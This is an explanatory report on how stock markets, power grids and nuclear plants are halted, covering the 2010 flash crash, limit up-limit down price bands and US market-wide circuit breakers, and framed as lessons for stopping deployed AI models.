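# Lessons from halting markets, power grids and other automated systems for stopping deployed AI

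## Why some automated systems are hard to stop

An emergency stop shuts down all or part of a running system to prevent or limit harm. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast, electricity companies cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and factories put a red button next to the conveyor belt. Cloud computing services and driverless taxis have also stopped, sometimes by an operator's choice and sometimes by accident. In 2026 governments gave the first orders to withdraw AI models already in use, which makes the older record of stopping markets, grids and machines worth studying.

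Here, a *halt* is a deliberate or automatic stop of all or part of a running system. Its *trigger* is the measurement or judgement that causes it, and its *scope* is how much of the system it stops. A *safe state* is a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm and people can leave it alone. The *fallback* is whatever takes over the work during the halt: people, an older system or, for AI, a weaker model.

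### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Much of the thinking about why complicated systems go out of control goes back to Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale. In 1979 he took on a position paper about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Until then he had mostly explained organisations by who held power in them, but he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) that he quickly decided this accident needed a different explanation. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributed it to two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity.

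Tight coupling means that the parts of a system affect one another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. For example, when cars are driving nose to tail on a motorway and the first driver touches the brakes, the next has half a second to react, and two cars further back collide. With a hundred metres between the cars, the same touch of the brakes affects no one. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow added that the steps in a tightly coupled system run in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build in any backup beforehand, because nobody will have time to improvise one. He also wrote that the processes "happen very fast and can't be turned off", and that operators cannot isolate the failed parts from the rest.

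Automated systems can be hard to stop because they act quickly or because they cannot be left unfinished. Speed was the problem in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US government's agency for healthcare research, emphasizes that once a tightly coupled process has begun, it must finish within a certain time. A surgeon, for example, can easily postpone an operation the day before but cannot abandon it halfway through.

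Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. Perrow's own example is a bad morning, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. You have an important appointment. The coffee pot cracks, you lose time making coffee another way, and in your hurry you lock your keys inside. The spare key is with a friend. Your neighbour would lend you his car, but its generator has failed. The bus drivers are on strike, and because of the strike there are no taxis either. Every one of these failures is trivial and most had a backup. Nobody designed a connection between a coffee pot and a lent key, yet that morning there was one. (Tight coupling does some of the damage here as well. Without a fixed appointment you would simply wait for a locksmith.)

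Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow gave the dam as an example of tight coupling alone. When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening but may be unable to stop the rest from failing. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision the following week. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's central claim was that in such systems, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards, however hard everyone tries to prevent it. He called these accidents "normal" because they belong to the system's design, not because they are frequent. He listed banking and finance among the susceptible systems and named software failures as a possible recent addition.

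Tight coupling shortens the time in which a halt can still help, and complexity makes it hard to know whether an alarm is real and what else will stop working when someone switches off one part. The two properties also require conflicting kinds of control. Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of a few odd small failures. He saw no clean way to resolve this conflict short of redesigning the system and accepting that it would run less efficiently.

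Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make systems prone to accidents, but reject his conclusion that some systems will have accidents whatever anyone does. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning extra backups and safety devices. They agree that redundancy adds complexity, and give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that engineers can also loosen the coupling, and that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct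 a mistake.

That seems right, and Perrow was closer to it than his reputation suggests. He used air traffic control as an example, and in a 2012 essay he recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much speed and efficiency people will give up for this. The Fermi case is also worth remembering because an emergency stop is itself an added safety device, which can fail in its own ways and have unplanned effects on everything around it.

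Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He denied that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents because, in his view, the managers had not tried hard to be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, cautions that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. Calling an AI system complex and tightly coupled proves little without identifying its parts and showing how one affects another.

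### Three ways for a system to go off

Accounts of large outages often don't distinguish between a deliberate shutdown, a tripped safety device and a wider loss of power. When a kitchen goes dark, somebody may have flipped the switch, a fuse may have blown, or the power may have failed across the whole street, and these look the same to a person standing in the kitchen.

Flipping a system's off switch is a deliberate halt, because somebody has judged that stopping is better than carrying on. People can also make that judgement in advance by writing a rule. For example, a market's circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. The pause is deliberate even though a computer applies it, because the people who wrote the rule were thinking about the market as a whole.

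A blown fuse is an automatic protective disconnection. It protects the wiring from damage, even though a freezer on the same circuit loses power. On a large network, such disconnections can cause a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one overloads or disconnects the next part. Each device may disconnect exactly as designed, but each disconnection may push more strain onto the equipment still running, until that disconnects too.

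A blackout is an unplanned collapse. No one chose its timing or extent, and no one prepared the state in which the grid came to rest, so repair crews have to begin by finding out what that state is. A planned halt of the same grid might have done far less damage, so it would be a mistake to treat the damage from a blackout as the damage from halting. Planning doesn't guarantee that a halt will go smoothly, though.

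### Five questions for every case

Share trading and driverless taxis have little in common as machinery. The same five questions nevertheless apply whenever one of them stops.

1. *What triggered the halt?* A measurement, such as a price or a voltage, works fast and can go off when nothing is wrong. A human judgement can take in more, but it takes time.
2. *How wide was its scope?* Stopping one share or one district costs less than stopping everything. It also achieves less if the fault has already spread.
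3. *Who had authority to stop the system?* This may be a device, an operator on shift, a chief executive or a regulator. Authority on paper is worth little if the holder cannot use it in the time that the coupling allows.
4. *Was the stopped condition a safe state?* If not, somebody has to keep working to prevent harm after the halt.
5. *How did people restart the system?* Turning it on again may take much longer than turning it off. A dead power grid, for instance, needs a black start, which means restarting it from power stations that need no outside electricity.

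### A reactor that is off still needs cooling

For most machinery, the fourth question is easy to answer. Pilz's *Fault tolerance*, a page from a maker of industrial safety equipment, explains that today's safety controls treat power off as the safe state because it stops all dangerous movement. Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017), an entry in the dictionary of international electrical standards, describes an intermediate condition in which equipment stays safe after a fault by giving up some of its functions. But according to *What is Safe state?*, an explainer on safety systems for industrial plants, some processes are safe only while they run continuously, and others must go through a series of steps to reach safety.

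A nuclear reactor is the standard example. To shut one down, operators or automatic systems push control rods into the core, which ends the chain reaction. But radioactive products of earlier fission remain in the fuel and keep giving off heat as they decay. *Decay Heat*, a training text for nuclear operators, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the previous power immediately after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, writes that it falls to less than 1% within a day, but that 1% in a large plant is still 30 megawatts. Operators cannot turn this heat off. They can only carry it away, usually by pumping water, and the pumps need electricity.

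The accident at Three Mile Island shows that a system can remain dangerous after a successful shutdown. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor automatically shut itself down in about one second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. That is very fast compared with most emergency stops. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how a relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water poured out. The staff misread the water level, cut back the emergency supply and turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted, though the release of radioactivity was small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Perrow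 counted four failures, each of which the staff could easily have handled if it had occurred alone.

After the reactors at Fukushima shut down in March 2011, the plant was safe only for as long as its electricity lasted. TEPCO, the plant's operator, describes in its *Accident Review* how the earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three running reactors, and how the emergency diesel generators started when the outside power failed. TEPCO has an interest in saying that its reactors shut down properly, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agrees that the automatic systems worked. The tsunami then flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and many of the batteries. Without enough cooling, the fuel overheated and was damaged, and the hydrogen it produced exploded in the reactor buildings.

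The same dependence is visible today at Zaporizhzhia, the six-reactor plant in Ukraine that Russian forces occupy. Its reactors are all in cold shutdown. On 20 August 2026 the plant lost its last working connection to the grid, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) quoted an IAEA warning that all power could run out within about ten days unless the line was restored or fuel deliveries resumed. The plant lost grid power again on 25 November, the 28th time since the start of the war that it had fallen back on its diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Four generators started automatically. To save fuel, staff then shut down two of them, along with the site's heating and every pump that removes heat from the reactors. Temperatures stayed within limits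 but rose, so the pumps would have to run again from time to time. Repairing the line required a local truce. New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026) quoted the plant's Russian-controlled management as saying that outside power had returned on the evening of 5 December.

Asking only whether a system is safe when stopped is often too blunt. Staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could safely leave the pumps off for a while, and it was more useful to know how long they could do so and what supplies they would need when that time ran out.

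### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose that an alarm goes off and nobody is sure whether the fault is real. A simple rule shows what the decision turns on. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the halt prevents all further harm. Stop the system if

p × h × T > c × d + R

The left side is the harm that a halt can be expected to avoid, where *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *h* is the harm it does per minute, and *T* is the number of minutes it would run if nobody stopped it. The right side is the loss from stopping, where *c* is the loss per minute of the halt, *d* is the number of minutes the system stays halted, and *R* is the fixed loss from restarting it.

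Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a real fault, which would do $10 million of harm a minute for 45 minutes. The expected harm is 0.1 × $10 million × 45, or $45 million. Halting the system costs $0.5 million a minute, plus $5 million for the restart. If the system is back in 15 minutes, the halt costs $7.5 million plus $5 million, or $12.5 million, and the operator should stop it. If the restart takes 16 hours, or 960 minutes, the halt costs $485 million and is a bad idea, even though the fault and the evidence for it are the same.

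The break-even point in this example is a halt of 80 minutes. With a 15-minute restart, stopping is justified if the chance that the fault is real is about 3%, so an operator can tolerate many false alarms. With a 16-hour restart, stopping isn't worth it even if the fault is certain to be real, because the halt costs $485 million and the fault would do $450 million of damage in total. If a fallback took over most of the work and cut the cost of the halt from $500,000 a minute to $40,000, the 16-hour halt would cost $43.4 million and would just be worth it at the original 10% chance of a real fault.

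Real decisions are more complicated than this. The harm per minute may not be constant, and in a cascade it grows as more parts fail, which favours stopping early. A halt may prevent only some of the harm, or it may replace the old danger with a new one, as with a reactor that has lost its pumps. Whoever decides to halt the system also has to estimate *d*, the time the restart will take, before anyone has tried it.

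## The flash crash of 2010 and the halts on single stocks that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell to about 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close. Most of the fall and most of the recovery each took only a few minutes. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared before the recovery, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An exchange in Chicago stopped trading in share index futures for five seconds, and prices there began to rise. In New York, one stock exchange slowed its trading while its competitors carried on, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent.

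### An algorithm that watched volume and ignored price

The official account is a joint report by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published it on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company owned a lot of shares and sold the contracts to protect itself against a general fall in share prices. The staff did not name the company, but CNNMoney noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

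The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price or time limit. The sale took about 20 minutes. When the same company sold 75,000 contracts at some point in the previous 12 months, it used a mixture of human traders and software that took account of price, and the sale took more than five hours.

A seller who targets a small share of trading volume should not move the price much, provided that high volume means plenty of buyers. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If panic triples the volume to 150,000, it sells 13,500, even though panic is the worst time to sell more.

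The figure of 150,000 is only an illustration, and the real volumes were lower. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, published them four days after the crash in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The last two columns here are calculated from its five-minute totals.

| New York time | E-mini contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 14,800 | 1,330 |
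| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 32,300 | 2,910 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 49,500 | 4,460 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 55,200 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 41,000 | 3,690 |

So within 15 minutes the algorithm's target rate nearly quadrupled, while the price was mostly falling.

Much of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to each other. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. The staff found that these firms had built up about 3,300 contracts by 2:41, more than they wanted, and sold about 2,000 of them over the next three minutes. The price dropped 3%. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but their holdings grew by only about 200. Each resale counted as new volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

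The algorithm could have done only so much of this alone. Its selling could have sustained itself without any other source of volume only if each contract it sold set off about 11 trades, counting the sale itself (0.09 × 11 ≈ 1). It seems more likely that the algorithm amplified the selling in a market where many other people were also trying to get out.

By 2:45:27 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts, and its algorithm was still selling.

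### Why five seconds were enough

Stop Logic, a feature of the exchange's software, halted the fall. It deals with stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Investors use these orders to limit their losses, but when buyers are scarce, one order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on.

Stop Logic checks whether stop orders are about to move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent at the time. If they are, the exchange puts the contract into a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders but no trade goes through. CME Group records that the E-mini entered this state at 2:45:28 and stayed in it for five seconds. The price at that moment, 1,056 points, was the low of the day.

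Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, though too short for a fund manager to do anything useful. During the pause, programs could place buy orders without the price moving away from them, and everyone could see those orders accumulate. The price also couldn't fall further and trigger more stop orders. The regulators' staff agreed with the exchange that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew in those seconds.

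The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause did not work by removing the big seller. As the table shows, the market was busiest after trading resumed. Economists who later examined the account records found that long-term investors sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts during the 13-minute fall, while other long-term investors bought only about 50,000. In the 23-minute recovery, the selling continued but buying caught up, with both figures above 110,000.

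The flash crash is only one event, and prices might have turned at about the same level without the pause. But whether or not the pause stopped the fall, a false alarm would have done almost no harm. In terms of the break-even rule from the previous section, the halt lasted five seconds and restarting caused almost no loss, so the exchange could use such a sensitive trigger and leave the decision to a computer.

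CME Group still uses pauses of this kind. Its *Velocity Logic* describes a version in which the exchange can put a contract into the reserve state if a trade would move the price too far within a set time.

### One exchange slows down and the others carry on

Futures recovered before many individual shares did. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism, the Liquidity Replenishment Point, which switched a share from automatic to slower, partly manual trading when its price moved too fast. But the same shares traded on many other electronic venues, which did not have to slow down when the NYSE did. Brokers' computers sent orders wherever they could trade immediately, and those venues had few buyers.

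By CME Group's times, the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the stock hit its low of $39.37 elsewhere 83 seconds later. The NYSE slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. At 2:47:54 someone sold Accenture shares, which had been worth about $40 that afternoon, for one cent each. But the third company in CME Group's account, the manufacturer 3M, hit its low at 2:45:47, almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, so the slowdown cannot explain that fall.

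The one-cent price was a stub quote. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share, had to display a price at all times. When they didn't want to trade, they posted prices they thought nobody would accept, such as a cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. On 6 May many of them withdrew their real prices because their systems paused automatically when the market moved too far. Each firm's emergency stop was sensible on its own, but together the stops removed most of the buyers, and ordinary customers' orders were filled at the stub quotes.

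That evening the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel every trade at a price more than 60% away from the level at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold at 61% below the earlier price got the shares back, and one who had sold at 59% below did not. Cancelling also punished some of the people who had helped. A trader who bought at the bottom and resold on the way up could lose the purchase and still owe the shares. Anyone who expects that will be slower to buy in the next crash. (The London Metal Exchange faced much larger objections when it cancelled a morning of nickel trades in 2022.)

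No one cancelled any index futures trades, as CME Group rightly emphasizes. The futures market, which stopped for five seconds, had settled all its trades by 10 May, when many share trades remained unsettled.

### The dispute over the cause

According to the regulators' staff, the fund's algorithm set off a shortage of buyers in index futures, and a shortage of buyers in individual shares followed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up the findings in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) as "there was no one culprit", though he also described the markets as going into shock when the 75,000-contract order arrived.

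CME Group had given a different explanation in May, before the staff report appeared. It argued that its futures market had stayed orderly and had steadied the other markets, that there was no evidence that trading algorithms in its market had caused the fall, and that the likely problem was the stock venues' mismatched rules. CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a fall of more than 5% in under five minutes, with the order book nearly empty, is hard to call orderly. But it was right about the stock venues. The futures selling described in the staff report explains why the whole market dropped, and the mismatched rules help to explain why Accenture sold for a cent.

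By the staff's own figures, the fund sold fewer than half its contracts before the low and the rest while prices were rising, which also weakens any simple account of its role in the crash.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. The economists with the account records classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded more than 1,455,000 contracts on 6 May, almost a third of the day's volume, but rarely held more than about 3,000 at once, far too few to account for the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. The economists concluded that the firms did not start the crash but that their trading made prices swing more, which seems the best reading of the evidence. It also means nobody could have counted on these firms to absorb the selling, however many trades they made on a normal day.

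In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing. He traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before they can trade, to give others a false idea of supply or demand. According to the charges, Sarao's program had as much as about $200 million of false sell orders in the market for more than two hours on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

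His orders probably made a weak market look weaker, but it is much less likely that he caused the crash. According to the prosecutors' own timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He also used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

The exchange's Stop Logic only had to detect that the price was about to move too far, so it could act before anyone had explained the crash. Regulators took nearly five months to produce an explanation, and prosecutors took five years to add another suspect.

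### How limit up-limit down works

The SEC first responded with a trial of pauses for single stocks, which its *Investor Bulletin* dates to June 2010. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, every venue had to stop trading it for five minutes. This fixed the lack of coordination between venues, but a completed trade triggered the pause, so one typing error could halt trading in a healthy company's shares. The rule halted its first stock, the Washington Post Company, in June 2010 after mistaken trades at about twice the normal price.

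On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, limit up-limit down, which blocks the bad trade instead of reacting to it. LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges and FINRA, who run the scheme together, sets out the current version. Two central data systems calculate a reference price for each share, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They then draw a band around it:

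price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The price band extends 5% above and below the reference price for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for shares at $3 or less. If a large company's reference price is $25, its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and no venue in the country may trade its shares outside that range during the regular trading day.

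If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to the bottom of the band, $23.75 in this example, the share enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If a buyer takes the offer in that time, or the seller withdraws it, trading continues as normal. Otherwise all venues stop trading the share for at least five minutes, and the exchange that lists it then restarts trading with an auction. Under this rule, with a reference price of $40, nobody could have sold Accenture for less than $38, let alone for a cent.

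The bands move with the price, so they stop sudden jumps but not steady losses. If a large company's shares fell by 1% every minute, with trades spread evenly, the five-minute average would stay only about 2.5% above the latest price. The share could lose 26% in half an hour without touching its lower band. This is deliberate, because a share price should be able to fall when the company is worth less. A separate rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, governs halts for falls across the whole market.

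### 24 August 2015

The rule's hardest test came on Monday, August 24, 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three halts each.

Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because professional traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than its basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares in the basket. They need to know what the basket is worth to do this, and that morning they often didn't know.

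Late openings were a larger part of the problem than halts in the shares that the funds held, which people often blame. The NYSE opened trading partly by hand on volatile days. The SEC's research note, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, five minutes into the trading day, and in 86% by 9:45. The unopened shares still traded on other venues, but few people trusted the prices. The published S&P 500 index was still using Friday's closing prices for those shares, so it showed a fall of only 5.2% while a large fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The market-wide circuit breaker never went off because it required a 7% fall in the index.

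Late openings cannot fully explain the price swings. According to InvestmentNews, a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though Nasdaq opens trading in its stocks electronically at 9:30.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined how the funds that paused differed from the rest. Of 1,569 funds, 302 paused. In the sample they analysed in detail, they compared the top and bottom quarters of funds on each measure. The quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume was seven times more likely to pause than the bottom quarter, and the quarter that lost the most standing orders was five times more likely. The gap was widest for how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500, with the top quarter 21 times more likely to pause. That would make sense if frightened investors were selling whatever let them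 exit the whole market fastest. The size of a fund made no consistent difference.

They also examined 20 very similar funds of US shares and found that four measures perfectly separated those that paused from those that did not. With only 20 funds, this is weak evidence that the measures could predict pauses. But because the funds held similar shares and so had similar values, changes in value alone are unlikely to explain why only some of them paused.

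The rule itself also caused halts. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund closed on Friday at $50, and on Monday morning the only buyer offers $20 while a seller asks $50. The midpoint is $35. The band for large funds in the first 15 minutes was 10%, so the fund could trade only between $31.50 and $38.50. Another buyer willing to pay a reasonable $48 would run into the upper limit and help trigger a halt. The SEC later noted that, in the exchanges' own analysis, most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade.

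### Repairs to the rule, and where it stands in 2026

The first fix, in July 2016, replaced that midpoint with the previous day's close ($50 in the example) as the usual first reference price for a security with no opening trade. The exchanges also began to agree on common procedures, because differences in when and how they had responded made that morning worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). An amendment in January 2017 required all other venues to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a paused security before trading it again. Previously, they could resume after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened it.

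In 2018 the exchanges asked the SEC to end the double-width bands in the first 15 minutes of the day and to make regular reviews part of the plan. The wide bands were meant to allow for volatile trading at the open, but they had not prevented the halts of August 2015. In Gerig and Murphy's sample, 180 of the 231 funds that paused first did so while the bands were at double width. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made limit up-limit down permanent, nearly seven years after the SEC approved it as a trial. Large companies' stocks still have double-width bands for the last 25 minutes of the day.

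The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 10,763 pauses under the rule in 2025, or about 43 per trading day, which was 22.5% more than in 2024. About 65% were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. At that rate, the 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015 would take about six weeks to accumulate. Shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and only 11% of these led to a pause, so the 15-second wait prevents most of the pauses that a trigger without it would cause. The committee saw no need to change the bands. But we can't tell from its counts how many pauses prevented a mistaken price and how many only delayed a correct one.

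The newest change covers overnight trading, which US exchanges were due to begin on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. These are much wider than the daytime bands, generally 20%, and stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices for each share, the official close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $100 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $90, it can trade overnight between $72, which is 20% below the lower price, and $120, which is 20% above the higher one.

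When a share hits an overnight band, staff at the listing exchange may decide to halt it, but there is no automatic pause. A halted share stays halted for the rest of the night because, according to the SEC, more buyers and sellers are likely to be around in the next session. A five-second pause worked for the E-mini because it was one of the busiest markets in the world and buyers could arrive within seconds. At three in the morning, buyers may be asleep, and a share that reopened after five minutes could easily still lack them. The bands were due to take effect on the same day as overnight trading, but the exchanges' filing under the LULD Plan made clear that trading could begin without them.

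## Market-wide trading halts in the United States, China and South Korea

Price bands on single stocks do little about a steady fall across the whole market. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in every share at once when a share index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. The United States has used such a rule since 1988, China tried one for four days in 2016, and South Korea's rule stopped the market 11 times between March and November 2026.

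### From Black Monday to 7%, 13% and 20%

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. Trading ran so far behind that many investors did not know what price they had sold at, or whether they had sold at all. A presidential commission recommended halts that would cover all the connected markets together, and the US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two.

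Points were a bad unit for the thresholds. The first threshold, 250 points, was about 12% of the Dow in 1988. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the Dow had risen much faster, so 350 points was less than 5%. On 27 October 1997 the index fell that far by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. In the 24 minutes after trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points and hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The Dow fell 7.2% in total and regained more than half of that the next day.

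In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These turned out to be rather high. The Dow was down about 9% at the worst moment of the flash crash of 2010, which was not enough to trigger the circuit breaker.

The current thresholds date from 2012, when the exchanges adopted them as a trial. MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading firms, sets out how they work:

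| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers after the halt and then falls 7% again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%. A central data system checks the index every second, and a single reading below the threshold is enough to trigger a halt. The system alerts the exchanges, and each exchange stops trading in the shares it lists. After 15 minutes, trading in each share restarts with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and matches as many as possible at one price.

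### Four halts in March 2020

This version of the rule first halted the market on Monday 9 March 2020, after a weekend of bad news about COVID-19 and a collapse in the oil price. It halted the market three more times in the following nine days, and all four halts were triggered by a 7% fall. The times and prices come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Close |
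|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell in the last 35 minutes | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the economy was closing down and there was good reason for shares to fall. At best, a halt can make the move to a new price more orderly.

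The halts worked well mechanically. Trading stopped on time in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options contracts, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest step was at CME, which did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff listened to a conference call, heard a colleague at the New York Stock Exchange announce the halt, and stopped index futures by hand, which took about a minute each time. Around 4,400 futures and related options contracts traded during those delays, and CME let the trades stand. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that were publicly reported after the halts began.

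### Selling that waited overnight

The 16 March halt came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had their opening auction. This was partly because of another halt the night before.

Index futures trade almost around the clock, and in March 2020 they could not trade overnight at more than 5% below their previous close. The E-mini reached this limit in the nights before 9, 12 and 16 March. If news on a Sunday evening convinces investors that shares are worth 8% less, the futures can fall only 5%. Investors know that this price is still too high, so sellers find no buyers and must wait. At 9:30 the next morning the limit no longer applies, and the waiting orders arrive together. Share trading then halts if the market falls 7%.

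Some fund trading did continue in the early morning, though it was a poor substitute for the main futures market. The MWCB Working Group found that before 9:30 the price of SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, ranged over as much as 10% on the halt days, compared with less than 1% on an average day in January.

In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit on futures from 5% to 7%, to match the threshold for shares, with temporary limits at 3.5%. It also now reopens futures ten minutes into a 15-minute share halt, so traders can see five minutes of futures prices before shares restart. The group rejected the alternative of lowering the share threshold to 5%, because earlier thresholds had proved too low.

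This is a problem with the scope of a halt. Stopping one market while a closely linked one is closed gives nobody a chance to buy at a lower price, and selling pressure builds up until the opening.

### Did the halts calm the market?

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts worked as intended. Quoted prices swung wildly before the halts and settled soon after the reopening auctions. More of the single-stock pauses that followed came from shares rising too fast than falling too fast, except on 18 March, when the two were about equal. The group recommended keeping the thresholds, continuing to allow halts just after the opening, and making the trial rule permanent.

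That conclusion deserves some skepticism, because the exchanges were assessing a rule they had written and operated, and they could not know what would have happened on those mornings without it. Prices always swing most in the first minutes of the day, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, so prices would have calmed somewhat by ten o'clock anyway. The group was fairly careful, writing only that the pattern "may be an indication" that the halts helped.

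The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global trade body, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, which summarises a study of shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. But market makers were more reluctant to trade than after a halt in a single stock, probably because a firm can hedge its position in one halted share by trading others, but not when the whole market is halted.

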